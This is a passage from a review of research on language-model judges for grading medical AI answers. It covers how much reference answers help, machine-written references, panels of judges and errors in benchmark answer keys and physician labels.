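The experts found nearly all of their colleagues' answers acceptable and preferred them to GPT-4o's. The judge gave the doctors' answers just over half marks in English and ranked GPT-4o's higher in both languages. A hospital relying on these grades would conclude that GPT-4o gives better wound advice than its doctors.

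The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o graded its own answers and had an extra reference when it did. But the doctors' low marks don't depend on that comparison. They fit the earlier evidence that a judge can treat one of many acceptable answers as the only one. The instructions reserve full marks for complete answers, and a judge with references tends to measure completeness against them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.5 to safe advice about a reopened wound on the sole of the foot, partly because the answer left out salicylic acid and new shoes, which the references mentioned.

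### The reasoning behind an answer

In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain. They selected 500 difficult questions from public medical data sets, and physicians wrote out the reasoning for each as a list of steps. Twelve language models answered the questions and explained their answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the explanations.

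With the reference, the judge checked whether the explanation supported each of the physicians' steps, one at a time. The score was the share of steps supported. Without the reference, the judge estimated how many steps the question needed, then counted how many of them the explanation covered.

Across the twelve models, the Pearson correlation with experts' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 with the physicians' steps and from 0.01 to 0.27 without them. Two features of the design make this difference larger than the benefit of a reference alone.

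According to the description of the procedure, ten medical professionals checked whether each annotated step was present in the explanation. The judge with the reference did the same, so the experts and the judge shared a list of steps and only had to agree on whether each one was there.

The second is that the judge without the reference had a different task. It had to invent the list as well as check it. One of the questions shows why that matters. A man in hospital after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows a new shadow on his lung. The physicians' steps are:

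1. The fever and blood results suggest a bacterial infection.
2. The timing, a week after admission, suggests pneumonia caught in hospital.
3. In early cases without a ventilator, the most common cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Llama 3.3 70B's explanation covered the first two steps but named a different bacterium, so it scored 2 out of 3. A judge that wrote its own list of steps might include easy ones, such as noting the cough and the crackles in the chest, and give credit for all of them. It would then give a higher score than the experts did, even if it correctly identified which steps the explanation contained.

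The judge scored generously without the reference steps, giving all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91. The experts' scores ran from 0.45 to 0.76, and the judge's scores with the steps ran from 0.48 to 0.77. Med42-70B, which the experts rated lowest, received 0.45 from them, 0.48 from the judge with the steps and 0.82 from the judge without them. The reference-free judge also ranked Qwen3-32B first, whereas the experts preferred MedGemma-27B.

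Zhou and colleagues therefore have good evidence that asking a model to set its own standard works badly. To isolate the effect of the reference, they would need to ask both judges for the same kind of score and compare the results with the judgments of experts who had not seen the steps.

### Lower scores on HIV questions

A change in scores can be mistaken for a gain in accuracy if nobody has compared both sets of scores with clinicians' judgments. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 63 questions about HIV, from basic facts to complex cases. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5 on qualities such as comprehension, reasoning and potential harm. The researchers then removed only the reference answer from the prompt and repeated the scoring, which is the right way to isolate its effect.

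With a reference answer, scores rose for every model, by 0.73 points on average. The rise was largest for Med42-70B, at 0.95, and smallest for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, at 0.38. Llama's answers were often plainly wrong or muddled, so a judge probably needed less help to find the faults in them.

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues conclude that the reference prevents inflated scores. This is likely, because judges without references often score too high, but their clinician data don't establish it. Four clinicians rated only nine answers, and the agreement figures appear to cover only the judge with the reference. That judge scored lower than the clinicians on comprehension and an average of 1.22 points higher on safety. If removing the reference raised both scores, the judge's scores could move closer to the clinicians' on comprehension and further from them on safety. Scoring the same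 nine answers without the reference would show whether this happens, though nine is too few for a firm conclusion.

### Why high agreement with a reference doesn't measure the gain

Many medical studies give the judge a reference answer every time and report close agreement with physicians. They don't report agreement without a reference, so they can't be used to calculate how much the reference improves grading.

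*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 40 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a doctor sent a question to a specialist, who answered it using the patient's chart. GPT-4.1 wrote its own reply to each question. Language-model judges and three physicians then decided whether that reply agreed with the specialist's. The best judge, DeepSeek R1, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). Its kappa with individual physicians was between 0.55 and 0.65, compared with 0.34 to 0.59 between pairs of physicians.

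This is a strong result for comparing two medical texts. There is no reference-free figure to compare it with, and there could hardly be one, because the judge was asked whether the reply matched the specialist's. The judge never had to recognise bad advice without the specialist's reply to compare against. It also didn't have to assess everything in the reply. In a separate analysis, 48.9% of the claims in GPT-4.1's replies concerned points that the specialist had not addressed.

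That analysis also shows that the benefit of a reference depends heavily on how the judge uses it. Wu and colleagues tried a second method, which split each reply into about 25 claims and checked each against the specialist's answer. Its kappa with the physicians was only 0.40. The physicians said that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided their verdict, whereas the second method gave every claim equal weight. Both methods used the same reference, so a study that compared the second method with a reference-free judge could have found a much smaller gain.

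Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) found even higher agreement between a physician and a language-model judge in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. They built an agent that questions simulated emergency patients, orders tests and makes a diagnosis, using real hospital records. The judge compared each diagnosis with the one in the record. The physician checked 200 of the verdicts without knowing whether each diagnosis came from the agent or a human doctor, and agreed with 96.5%. Most of the seven disagreements were about how precise a diagnosis had to be, for example whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as pneumonia.

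With the recorded diagnosis in the prompt, the judge mainly had to recognise when two names meant the same disease. Most of the diagnoses were also right. On the cases that both handled, the agent diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for a group of board-certified physicians. If the 200 cases were similar, a judge that accepted every diagnosis would have agreed with the physician on roughly 80% or more of them.

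Without the recorded diagnosis, the judge would have had to diagnose the patient from the history and test results. Ferber and colleagues did not test the judge this way, so the size of the gain is unknown. High agreement doesn't by itself show that a reference was responsible, because Collaco and colleagues' judge also agreed closely with physicians, and it had approved guidance but no reference answer.

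### A test on patient records that also changed the question

In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) removed the correct answer from the judge's prompt but also changed the rest of the prompt. The study compares ways of choosing excerpts from long patient records so that a language model can answer questions about them. Claude Haiku judged the responses to 83 questions, first with the correct evidence from the record and then without it, in what Basu calls an "oracle-blind" test.

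A judge given the evidence had to decide whether the response answered the question correctly, while a judge without it had to decide whether the response gave a specific, direct answer or hedged. If the record shows a blood-sugar marker of 7.2% and the response confidently gives 8.9%, it should fail the first test and pass the second. A correct response that begins with a cautious phrase might pass the first and fail the second.

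For Basu's own method of choosing excerpts, the judge accepted 21 of the 83 responses with the evidence and 14 without it. The two verdicts matched on 65.1% of responses. These figures imply that only three responses passed both times, about as many as one would expect by chance. Basu points out that the method still ranked first among the six tested without the evidence, at 16.9% against at most 9.6% for the others. However, 11 of the 14 responses accepted without the evidence were rejected with it.

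The test therefore can't show what the evidence added to the judge's accuracy, and no clinician graded the responses to show which verdicts were right. For a fair comparison, the judge without the evidence would have needed both the original question and the patient's record.

### What the gain depends on

The table lists the comparisons in which researchers checked the judge against clinicians both with and without a reference answer. The correlations are of different kinds, so the rows show the direction and rough size of each gain, but the gains can't be ranked exactly.

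| Study | What the judge graded | No reference | With reference | Clinicians' access to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 150 answers about rare diseases | 0.18 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | Had read it as one of seven unnamed answers |
| Yim and colleagues, wounds | Answers to questions with photographs | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.38 | Could consult it |
| Yim and colleagues, skin | Answers to questions with photographs | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.38 to 0.46 | Could consult it |
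| Zhou and colleagues | Explanations for 500 exam questions | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.68 to 0.87 | Checked the same steps as the judge |

The gain was largest in the study where the clinicians and the judge worked from the same list. This would be expected if a shared reference inflates agreement, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The rare-disease study is the best guide to the true effect because its specialists scored without an answer key. Having a reference answer improved half of its judges by 0.16 to 0.32 and the other half by less than 0.07.

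References helped weak judges most but did not make them as good as strong ones. In the rare-disease study, every open-weight judge did worse with a reference than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did without one. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, by contrast, a small model with human-written references beat GPT-4o without them. The questions in that study had unambiguous answers, whereas a reply to a patient with a rare disease can differ from the reference in many ways that a judge has to assess for itself. Very small models may be unable to compare an answer with a reference at all. When Zhou and colleagues gave ten judges the same explanations and the same physicians' steps, the seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while the three smallest, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave average scores between 0.70 and 0.89.

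Whether a judge is strong depends on the task. A reference answer raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.03 on rare diseases but by 0.24 on skin photographs. This fits the finding from outside medicine that references help most on questions the judge would have answered wrongly. None of the three medical studies separated out those questions. Doing so would show whether the gain is large on the hardest cases even when the average gain is modest.

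The evidence is also limited. Zhao and colleagues' 150 answers come from only 25 questions about one group of diseases. Yim and colleagues' test sets contain 100 skin questions and 93 wound questions, and two doctors rated each set in English. Zhou and colleagues use many more questions, but their labels are the least independent of the three. None of the studies covers radiology reports or discharge summaries.

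A team that already has physician labels for its own outputs can measure how much reference answers improve grading. Zhao and colleagues paid about 0.23 cents per answer to grade with GPT-4o, so grading 150 answers both with and without references would cost about 70 cents.

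## Can a stronger judge or a machine-written reference replace a human-written one?

In the rare-disease study, references helped weak judges a lot and most of the strong ones only a little. This suggests that judges may need references less as models improve, because a reference adds no information when the judge can already produce the correct answer. Where a reference still helps, a language model might write it far more cheaply than a physician could.

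### How much the strongest models know

The best models now get almost every medical exam question right. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Few hospitals could use Darwin as a judge, since TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes it as a research preview for partner institutions and researchers. But widely available models score nearly as well. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 exams for specialist training in Spain, which cover medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best of 12 set-ups answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. On about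 four fifths of the questions, all 12 were right, so even the weakest of these models would not have needed a reference answer for those questions.

A judge that fails only 5% of questions may still miss many wrong answers, because the chatbot it grades may be just as good. Suppose both fail 50 questions in a test of 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, the judge can answer all but two or three of the chatbot's 50 failed questions correctly. If they fail the same questions, the judge can answer none of the 50 correctly, and the reference matters for every chatbot mistake. Exam scores can't distinguish these cases. The mistakes shared among HealthBench judges suggest that the actual overlap is somewhere in between.

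An evaluator can't easily guess which questions the judge will fail. In the Spanish exams, how hard a question was for people correlated only 0.40 with how hard it was for the models. A team that wrote references just for the questions its physicians found difficult would therefore leave out many that the judge needs. Image questions are one known weak spot. Even when the models received the image, their odds of answering correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. This fits Yim and colleagues' finding that references helped GPT-4o considerably with photographs of skin conditions.

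The models also score much lower on open-ended clinical work than on exams. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored a length-adjusted 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. The test is hard by design. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's Physician Leadership. Still, a model whose own replies leave out many of the points physicians look for may not detect when another model leaves them out.

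OpenAI graded the Claude models' replies with GPT-5.4, an older model, following the benchmark's intended procedure. An older judge can work here because it applies physician-written rubrics, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the judge's own knowledge.

### What a stronger judge still cannot know

Some answers depend on facts that training cannot supply, such as whether a particular patient takes warfarin. A hospital's first-choice antibiotic for a urinary infection may depend on its own protocol. A guideline published last week is missing from the training data, though a judge with web search might find it. Exams don't test this kind of knowledge, because their questions normally include all the patient facts needed to answer them. Kumar and colleagues' results also suggest that judges need information from outside their training, since the most expensive judge did far worse without the source documents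 than the cheapest did with them.

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a missing fact probably misled several language-model judges. A panel of physicians considered a diagnosis risky for a patient with a stroke, because doctors manage strokes differently in younger and older patients. The judges gave it a much better safety score. Their prompt included the physicians' diagnoses and reasoning as a reference, but not the patient's age. A more capable model given the same prompt would also have lacked the patient's age.

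A machine-written reference has this limit too. If the model that writes it isn't given the medication list, the reference may well describe ibuprofen as safe. The model therefore needs the same source record as a judge without a reference. Once it has the record, or when the question depends on general medical knowledge, there are three ways to generate a reference: the judge can answer the question before grading, a stronger model can answer it, or a model can revise the candidate answer.

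### When the judge writes its own reference

A judge can write its own reference with one extra call. The main benefit is that the judge works out an answer before it reads the candidate's. Zheng and colleagues proposed this method because errors in the answers being graded misled judges even on problems they could solve.

The method helps least on questions the judge cannot answer, because the reference will be wrong too. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's own answers did not improve its grading on questions it had failed. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the assumption that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. They collected several GPT-4o answers to each hard question and kept the questions it had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Pairing a correct answer with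 an incorrect one gave 350 pairs. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing at picking the correct answer.

A self-written reference can still help a judge that gets a question right on some attempts but not others. A model that solves a problem in six of ten attempts will write a correct reference 60% of the time, and the most common answer from several attempts will be right more often. But if the model has learned the wrong dose of paracetamol, it will probably write the same wrong reference every time. Tan and colleagues did not test such cases, because they dropped every question that GPT-4o always got wrong.

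### When a stronger model writes the reference

The largest test of references from a stronger model is in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, published in February 2026. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges were 11 weaker open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge used the references to choose the better answer in 1,385 pairs, and compared the answers in both orders. The pairs came from five data sets covering instruction following, conversation and summarising. Accuracy is the share of choices that matched the human annotators' preference.

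| Reference | Instructions to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Basic prompt from earlier work | 72.3% |
| None | The researchers' improved prompt | 73.7% |
| Written by the judge | Little guidance on using it | 73.3% |
| Written by GPT-4o | The same prompt as for the judge's own reference | 74.0% |
| Written by GPT-4o | Choose the answer more similar to it | 77.7% |
| Written by GPT-4o | Check facts and quality against it | 79.1% |

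Judges given GPT-4o's references and the best instructions were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than judges given the researchers' own prompt without a reference. The instructions mattered more than which model wrote the reference. When the judges had little guidance, replacing their own references with GPT-4o's raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Better instructions for using GPT-4o's references added another 5.1 points.

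Weak judges again gained the most. With references, Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse. Gemma 2 9B reached 85.7% with references, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B without them, although Llama is nearly eight times as large. A hospital that runs models on its own computers might therefore use references from a stronger model instead of buying hardware for a larger judge.

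Like GPT-4 in the rare-disease study, GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself, with an accuracy of 87.6% with them and 86.8% without. Even references from weak models helped a little. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% without references, 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, an older model of similar size, and 73.5% with GPT-4o's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any reasonable answer to compare with.

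Using more references barely improved accuracy. The researchers had the judges decide once with each reference and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, so using five references took five times as many calls as using one and gained less than one percentage point. Putting three references into a single prompt gave lower accuracy than using one, though the instructions also differed.

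#### Why the result may not carry over to clinical grading

These figures measure whether judges agree with people about which of two answers is better. They don't measure whether either answer is safe, and none of the data sets is medical. The researchers also had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and references raised the open-weight judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. But a judge was counted as accurate if it gave the preferred answer the higher score, so it could be correct while giving 5 to a harmful reply and 4 to a worse one.

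The best prompt tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which could also cause harm in medicine. This instruction makes sense when someone has asked for a short answer, but a good reply about ibuprofen might add a warning about kidney disease that the reference omits. A medical team would need to change the instruction and test the new prompt against physicians' labels.

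### When a model revises the candidate answer

A reference from a stronger model can still be one good answer among many, so a judge using it may penalise other good answers. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by building the reference from the candidate answer. A language model improves the candidate answer, given the question and the criterion, and the judge then grades the original using the improved version as its reference. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with knee pain to use cold packs but doesn't mention when to see a doctor. The improved version would keep the cold packs and add the missing advice, so the judge would see the omission without penalising the chatbot for not suggesting paracetamol.

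Zhang and colleagues compared the method with human-written references on four writing tasks. The table shows the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores. GPT-4 also made the revisions.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Revised candidate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Translations | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Texts describing data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
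| Stories | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

Human-written references made story grading worse, since a good story can differ widely from the reference. Using revised answers as references avoided this harm but was only slightly better than using no reference. Revising had no advantage for translations, where the human reference is usually already close to the candidate.

The extra call to the model doesn't explain the gains. In a separate test on pairs of answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair three times without a reference and took the majority vote. On LLMBar, a data set of instructions with misleadingly attractive wrong answers, this gave 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for one judgment with a revised answer as the reference. Using an ordinary GPT-4 answer as the reference did slightly better, at 79.9%, probably because these instructions tend to have a single right response.

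The method's weakness in medicine is that it depends on the reviser detecting the error. If the reviser makes the same mistake as the chatbot about a dose of paracetamol, it will leave the wrong dose in place. The reference then contains the mistake, and the judge has more reason to accept that dose than it would have with no reference.

One result seems to contradict this. On JudgeBench, a set of questions that GPT-4o often gets wrong, revising raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.3% to 64.0%. But JudgeBench requires a choice between two answers, one of them correct, and the reviser is given both. It may identify the correct one and build the reference from it. A judge grading a single reply from a hospital's chatbot would not have that help. Zhang and colleagues also did not test medical answers, so the gain may not carry over.

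### Does a person have to write the reference?

When a judge compares two texts, the reference needs to be correct and complete, but it hardly matters who wrote it. A machine-written reference that a physician has checked should therefore do nearly as well as one the physician wrote. Krumdick and colleagues accept such references but insist on the checking, and GPT-4's faulty references for MT-Bench show why.

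*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes a small direct test. The researchers picked 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged using its own references, and an expert corrected those references without seeing the two candidate answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 319 pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and the three other judges tested gained 1.8 or 1.9 points.

For GPT-4o, the gain was about five more correct choices, so roughly 18 of the 23 errors remained even with a corrected reference. The text of the reference was probably not the main problem in those cases. The test can't show what would happen if experts rewrote all the references, because they edited only 7% of them and chose those from GPT-4o's failures. Still, the gain shows that people can improve a judge by correcting a few machine-written references, without writing any from scratch.

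Checking a machine-written reference should take a physician less time than writing one, but a missing warning is harder to spot than a wrong dose, which is visible on the page. The physician could guard against such omissions by listing the essential points before reading the draft. A team could also save time by having two models write references and checking only those that disagree, but this would miss any error both models made. Shared errors are also the main difficulty with panels of judges.

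### Why a panel of judges can share an error

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by averaging or voting. Rouillard and colleagues tested a panel on medical diagnoses. Pairs of physicians agreed on diagnoses for 300 cases from South African public hospitals, then scored 330 diagnoses made by language models or hospital doctors. They rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on qualities including accuracy and patient safety. Three judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored the same diagnoses using the physicians' own diagnoses and reasoning as the reference, and the panel's score was the average of the three.

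The panel's ranking of the diagnoses was closer to the physicians' ranking than any single judge's was. The judges also showed no clear sign of favouring models from their own company, with a difference of at most 0.041 points on the five-point scale.

But averaging the judges' scores did not produce fewer severe errors than using o3 alone. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the physicians rated a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and a judge scored it at least 3 points higher. The rate was 3.2% for o3, 5.3% for Claude, 7.4% for Gemini and 4.2% for the panel. The difference between o3 and the panel was a single case.

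At least one judge made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and most of the judges made the error on five of those eight. The percentages imply that there were 95 risky diagnoses. If the judges had erred independently at the same rates, two or more would be expected to err on the same diagnosis in fewer than one of the 95.

A simple model shows why averaging can't remove a shared error. Suppose each judge's score differs from the physicians' score by a shared error, the same for all judges, plus an individual error that is independent of the other judges' errors. If S is the variance of the shared errors and U the variance of the individual ones, then for n judges:

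variance of the average's error = S + U / n

If S and U are both 0.3, the variance is 0.6 for one judge, 0.4 for three and 0.33 for ten, and it never falls below 0.3 however many judges a team adds. In the stroke case, all the judges had the same prompt, which left out the patient's age, so ten judges would have lacked it too. Averaging also doesn't remove a general tendency to score high or low. Each of the three judges was stricter than the physicians on average, so the panel was too, and Rouillard and colleagues needed the physicians' scores to correct for this.

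The five severe errors that most of the judges made are better evidence of shared errors than the high correlation among their scores (0.57 to 0.76). The correlation alone isn't evidence, because accurate judges would also agree with each other. Five cases are too few, however, to say how common such errors are in general.

Physicians can make the same kind of error. A second group of physicians, who had the same information as the judges, rescored 30 of the diagnoses and had a severe error rate of 16.7%. Few of the 30 were risky, so this rate is very uncertain, but the judges may have been at least as safe as a second opinion from physicians with limited information.

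A panel may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for producing an average. The severe error rates imply that all three judges made the error on only two of the eight diagnoses. On the other six, at least one judge gave a lower safety score, so sending split verdicts to a physician might have caught some of them. The added work for physicians would depend on how often the judges also disagree about harmless diagnoses.

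## Are medical reference answers and physician labels themselves reliable?

A language-model judge that follows its reference answer perfectly will repeat any errors in it, and errors in physician labels make a check of the judge against them less reliable. Some medical questions can be settled by a test such as a biopsy, but most of the references and labels described so far rest on someone's judgement. How much to trust them depends on who made the judgement and how many others checked it.

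### Four kinds of reference answer

The most reliable reference is a confirmed outcome, such as a biopsy that shows whether a lump was cancer, because it doesn't depend on what any physician expected beforehand. It can still be wrong, since pathologists sometimes read the same slide differently. It also leaves some questions open, such as whether earlier advice was reasonable. Suppose a 25-year-old woman describes a smooth, movable breast lump, and a chatbot replies that it is probably benign but that a doctor should examine it within two weeks. That advice is reasonable even if a biopsy later finds cancer, but a judge whose reference answer is "breast cancer" might mark it wrong.

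A guideline recommendation is firm once the evaluators have chosen a guideline, a version and a country, but different choices can give different answers. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists medical calculators with more than one valid version, including MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease, and its successor MELD 3.0. Guidelines also describe typical patients, and a physician may have good reason to depart from a guideline for a particular patient.

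An expert consensus is an answer that several specialists agree on, often after discussion. It removes many individual mistakes, but specialists with similar training may share a belief that later research overturns. An answer from one clinician, such as the physicians' replies in *ThReadMed-QA* or the specialists' replies in Wu and colleagues' study, is cheaper but less certain. Even an excellent answer of this kind doesn't show whether a colleague would have written the same.

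*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) allows a guideline, a consensus and single clinicians to be compared on one task. A senior cardiologist wrote 30 short outpatient notes about invented patients. The task was to place each patient in one of three categories of cardiovascular risk under European guidelines. For most patients, this means calculating the ten-year risk with the SCORE2 formula and comparing it with the threshold for the patient's age.

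A committee of three other senior cardiologists set the reference standard. They disagreed at first on 3 of the 30 patients and settled those cases by discussion. Eight more clinicians, two of them cardiologists, then classified the same patients. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by two categories four times as heavily as a miss by one. Kappa with the committee was 0.52 for all eight together (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.67), but for individual clinicians it ranged from 0.15, not far above chance, to 0.93. If an evaluator had used one of the eight as the reference, its quality would have depended heavily on which clinician they chose.

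The formula can be used to check the committee's categories. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applies, the researchers used a spreadsheet to apply the formula to details that eleven language models had extracted from the notes. The resulting categories agreed with the committee's at a kappa of 0.85 to 0.90. For questions like these, a team could therefore calculate most of its reference answers instead of convening a panel. Extractions from six of the models gave the same kappa of 0.90, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement came from the same few patients. The committee may have departed from the formula for those patients, or their notes may have been unclear.

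### How often are answer keys wrong?

Some benchmark answer keys contain obvious errors, even though they are usually presented as settled. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question whose key linked chewing to the ninth cranial nerve instead of the fifth. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a physician reviewed samples from four widely used question sets and found some questions that nobody could answer, including one that depended on a missing ECG.

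*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a review in which clinicians checked MedQA's exam questions for missing information, wrong reference answers and ambiguity. Wrong reference answers can be corrected, but changing the answer doesn't fix a question that lacks the information needed to answer it.

Three audits give figures on the reliability of medical reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) examines a new benchmark of questions about hospital records. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) examines MedQA and three other sets of medical questions.

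| Audit | Questions checked | Judged faulty | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 1,047 | At least 27% | A language model, with physicians checking 50 answers |
| Stinard | 120 | 56% | One physician, who had also built the benchmark |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 612, not chosen at random | 20% | A language model |

None of these figures is an error rate for medical benchmarks in general, because software produced most of the answers in the first two keys and the third audit covered only selected questions.

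#### Calculated scores

MedCalc-Bench's developers used GPT-4 to extract values from each patient's notes and scripts to calculate the answers. Both steps introduced errors: GPT-4 apparently mistook haemoglobin for albumin in one case, and a script counted part of a coma score twice in another. Some questions had no correct answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

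Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate every answer five times without seeing the original key, and generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, with one physician per answer. Their results matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. The original key is much more accurate overall than this sample suggests, because the researchers picked these 50 for how much the original and new answers differed. In the 13 cases where the physician disagreed with the new answer, either could be wrong, and a second physician would have helped show which.

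The faulty key made good models look worse. On the 887 questions with a new answer, four leading models scored 62.5% to 69.4% with the original key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected one. The true difference may be smaller, since a language model supplied most of the corrections and the tested models may share some of its mistakes.

Wrong answer keys also harm models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, while the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

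Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code behind all 55 of the benchmark's calculators and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, a misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. At least one correction was an update from an older version of MELD to MELD 3.0, so an answer key can become outdated without anyone making a mistake.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because a better model makes fewer mistakes of its own while the errors in the key remain. In the same audit, a mid-range model failed 198 questions even with the formula in its prompt, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the strongest model, solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the other 58 failures to the key or the scoring and 10 to ambiguity, which leaves 29 probable mistakes by the model. This split is approximate because it relied partly on GPT-5.2's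 assessment of its own answers. If it is roughly right, half of GPT-5.2's apparent failures were not clearly the model's mistakes.

#### Questions from patients' records

Software also wrote the first reference answers for *ClinicalBench*, and a physician corrected 54 of them. Eight of the remaining answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient, because the software had taken it from the family history.

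The 56% in the table is based on one emergency physician's judgment. When Stinard and two other physicians rated 100 pairs of model answers, their agreement was only 0.413 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders. Another physician might have found a different share of the references defective, though probably still a large one.

#### Exam questions and rankings

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. When they removed the 125 questions that the audit had flagged, every model's score rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same except for one tied pair. Wrong answer keys may therefore affect models' scores more than their rankings. This evidence is provisional because no clinician reviewed the flagged questions. A language-model auditor may also tend to flag questions where it agrees with the models being tested, and removing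 those questions would raise every score whether or not the key was wrong.

An exam key also gives only the best of the listed options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and had a judge compare free-text answers with the key, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of the drop probably occurred because questions are harder without options, but the judge may also have rejected some good answers that weren't in the key, as in the Polish exams.

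An answer key isn't necessarily wrong when clinicians disagree with it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians examine 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. Choosing questions this way probably raises the share with faulty keys. One group of clinicians agreed with the key on 45.6% of the first 149 questions. After the researchers told them that the language model did poorly on this set, they agreed with the key on 57.6% of the remaining 170. Graders' labels can depend on what they know about the system, though the rise here may be due to the change in questions instead. The researchers often could not tell whether the key was wrong, the clinicians were wrong, or UK-trained clinicians were applying different standards from those behind a US exam.

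### How far physicians agree on what is correct

Having several physicians grade the same answers at least shows how much their labels vary. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Clinician-level agreement without clinical caution* for MedQADE, a German benchmark of 3,800 question-answer sets. Each set has one fill-in-the-blank question and answers from five language models. The questions come from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for the German state exam. One asks what triggers Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in two thirds of cases, and the expected answer is "previous infections".

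Nine neurologists marked answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All nine graded the same 200 sets. Two of them graded each of the other 3,600, and a paediatrician re-evaluated the sets on which the two disagreed. Nine language models judged all 3,800 sets under nearly the same instructions. The physicians and the models both saw the flashcard's answer, but were told to use it for orientation, not as a grading key. Seeing it may still have made their verdicts more similar.

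The article has at least two versions, from August and October 2026. In the October version, the mean kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612 for correctness, excluding answers on which either physician abstained. That is modest agreement for short factual questions when the physicians could see an expected answer. Physicians agreed far less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208. A team that wants to report how well a judge does on "hard" questions would need to average difficulty ratings from many physicians.

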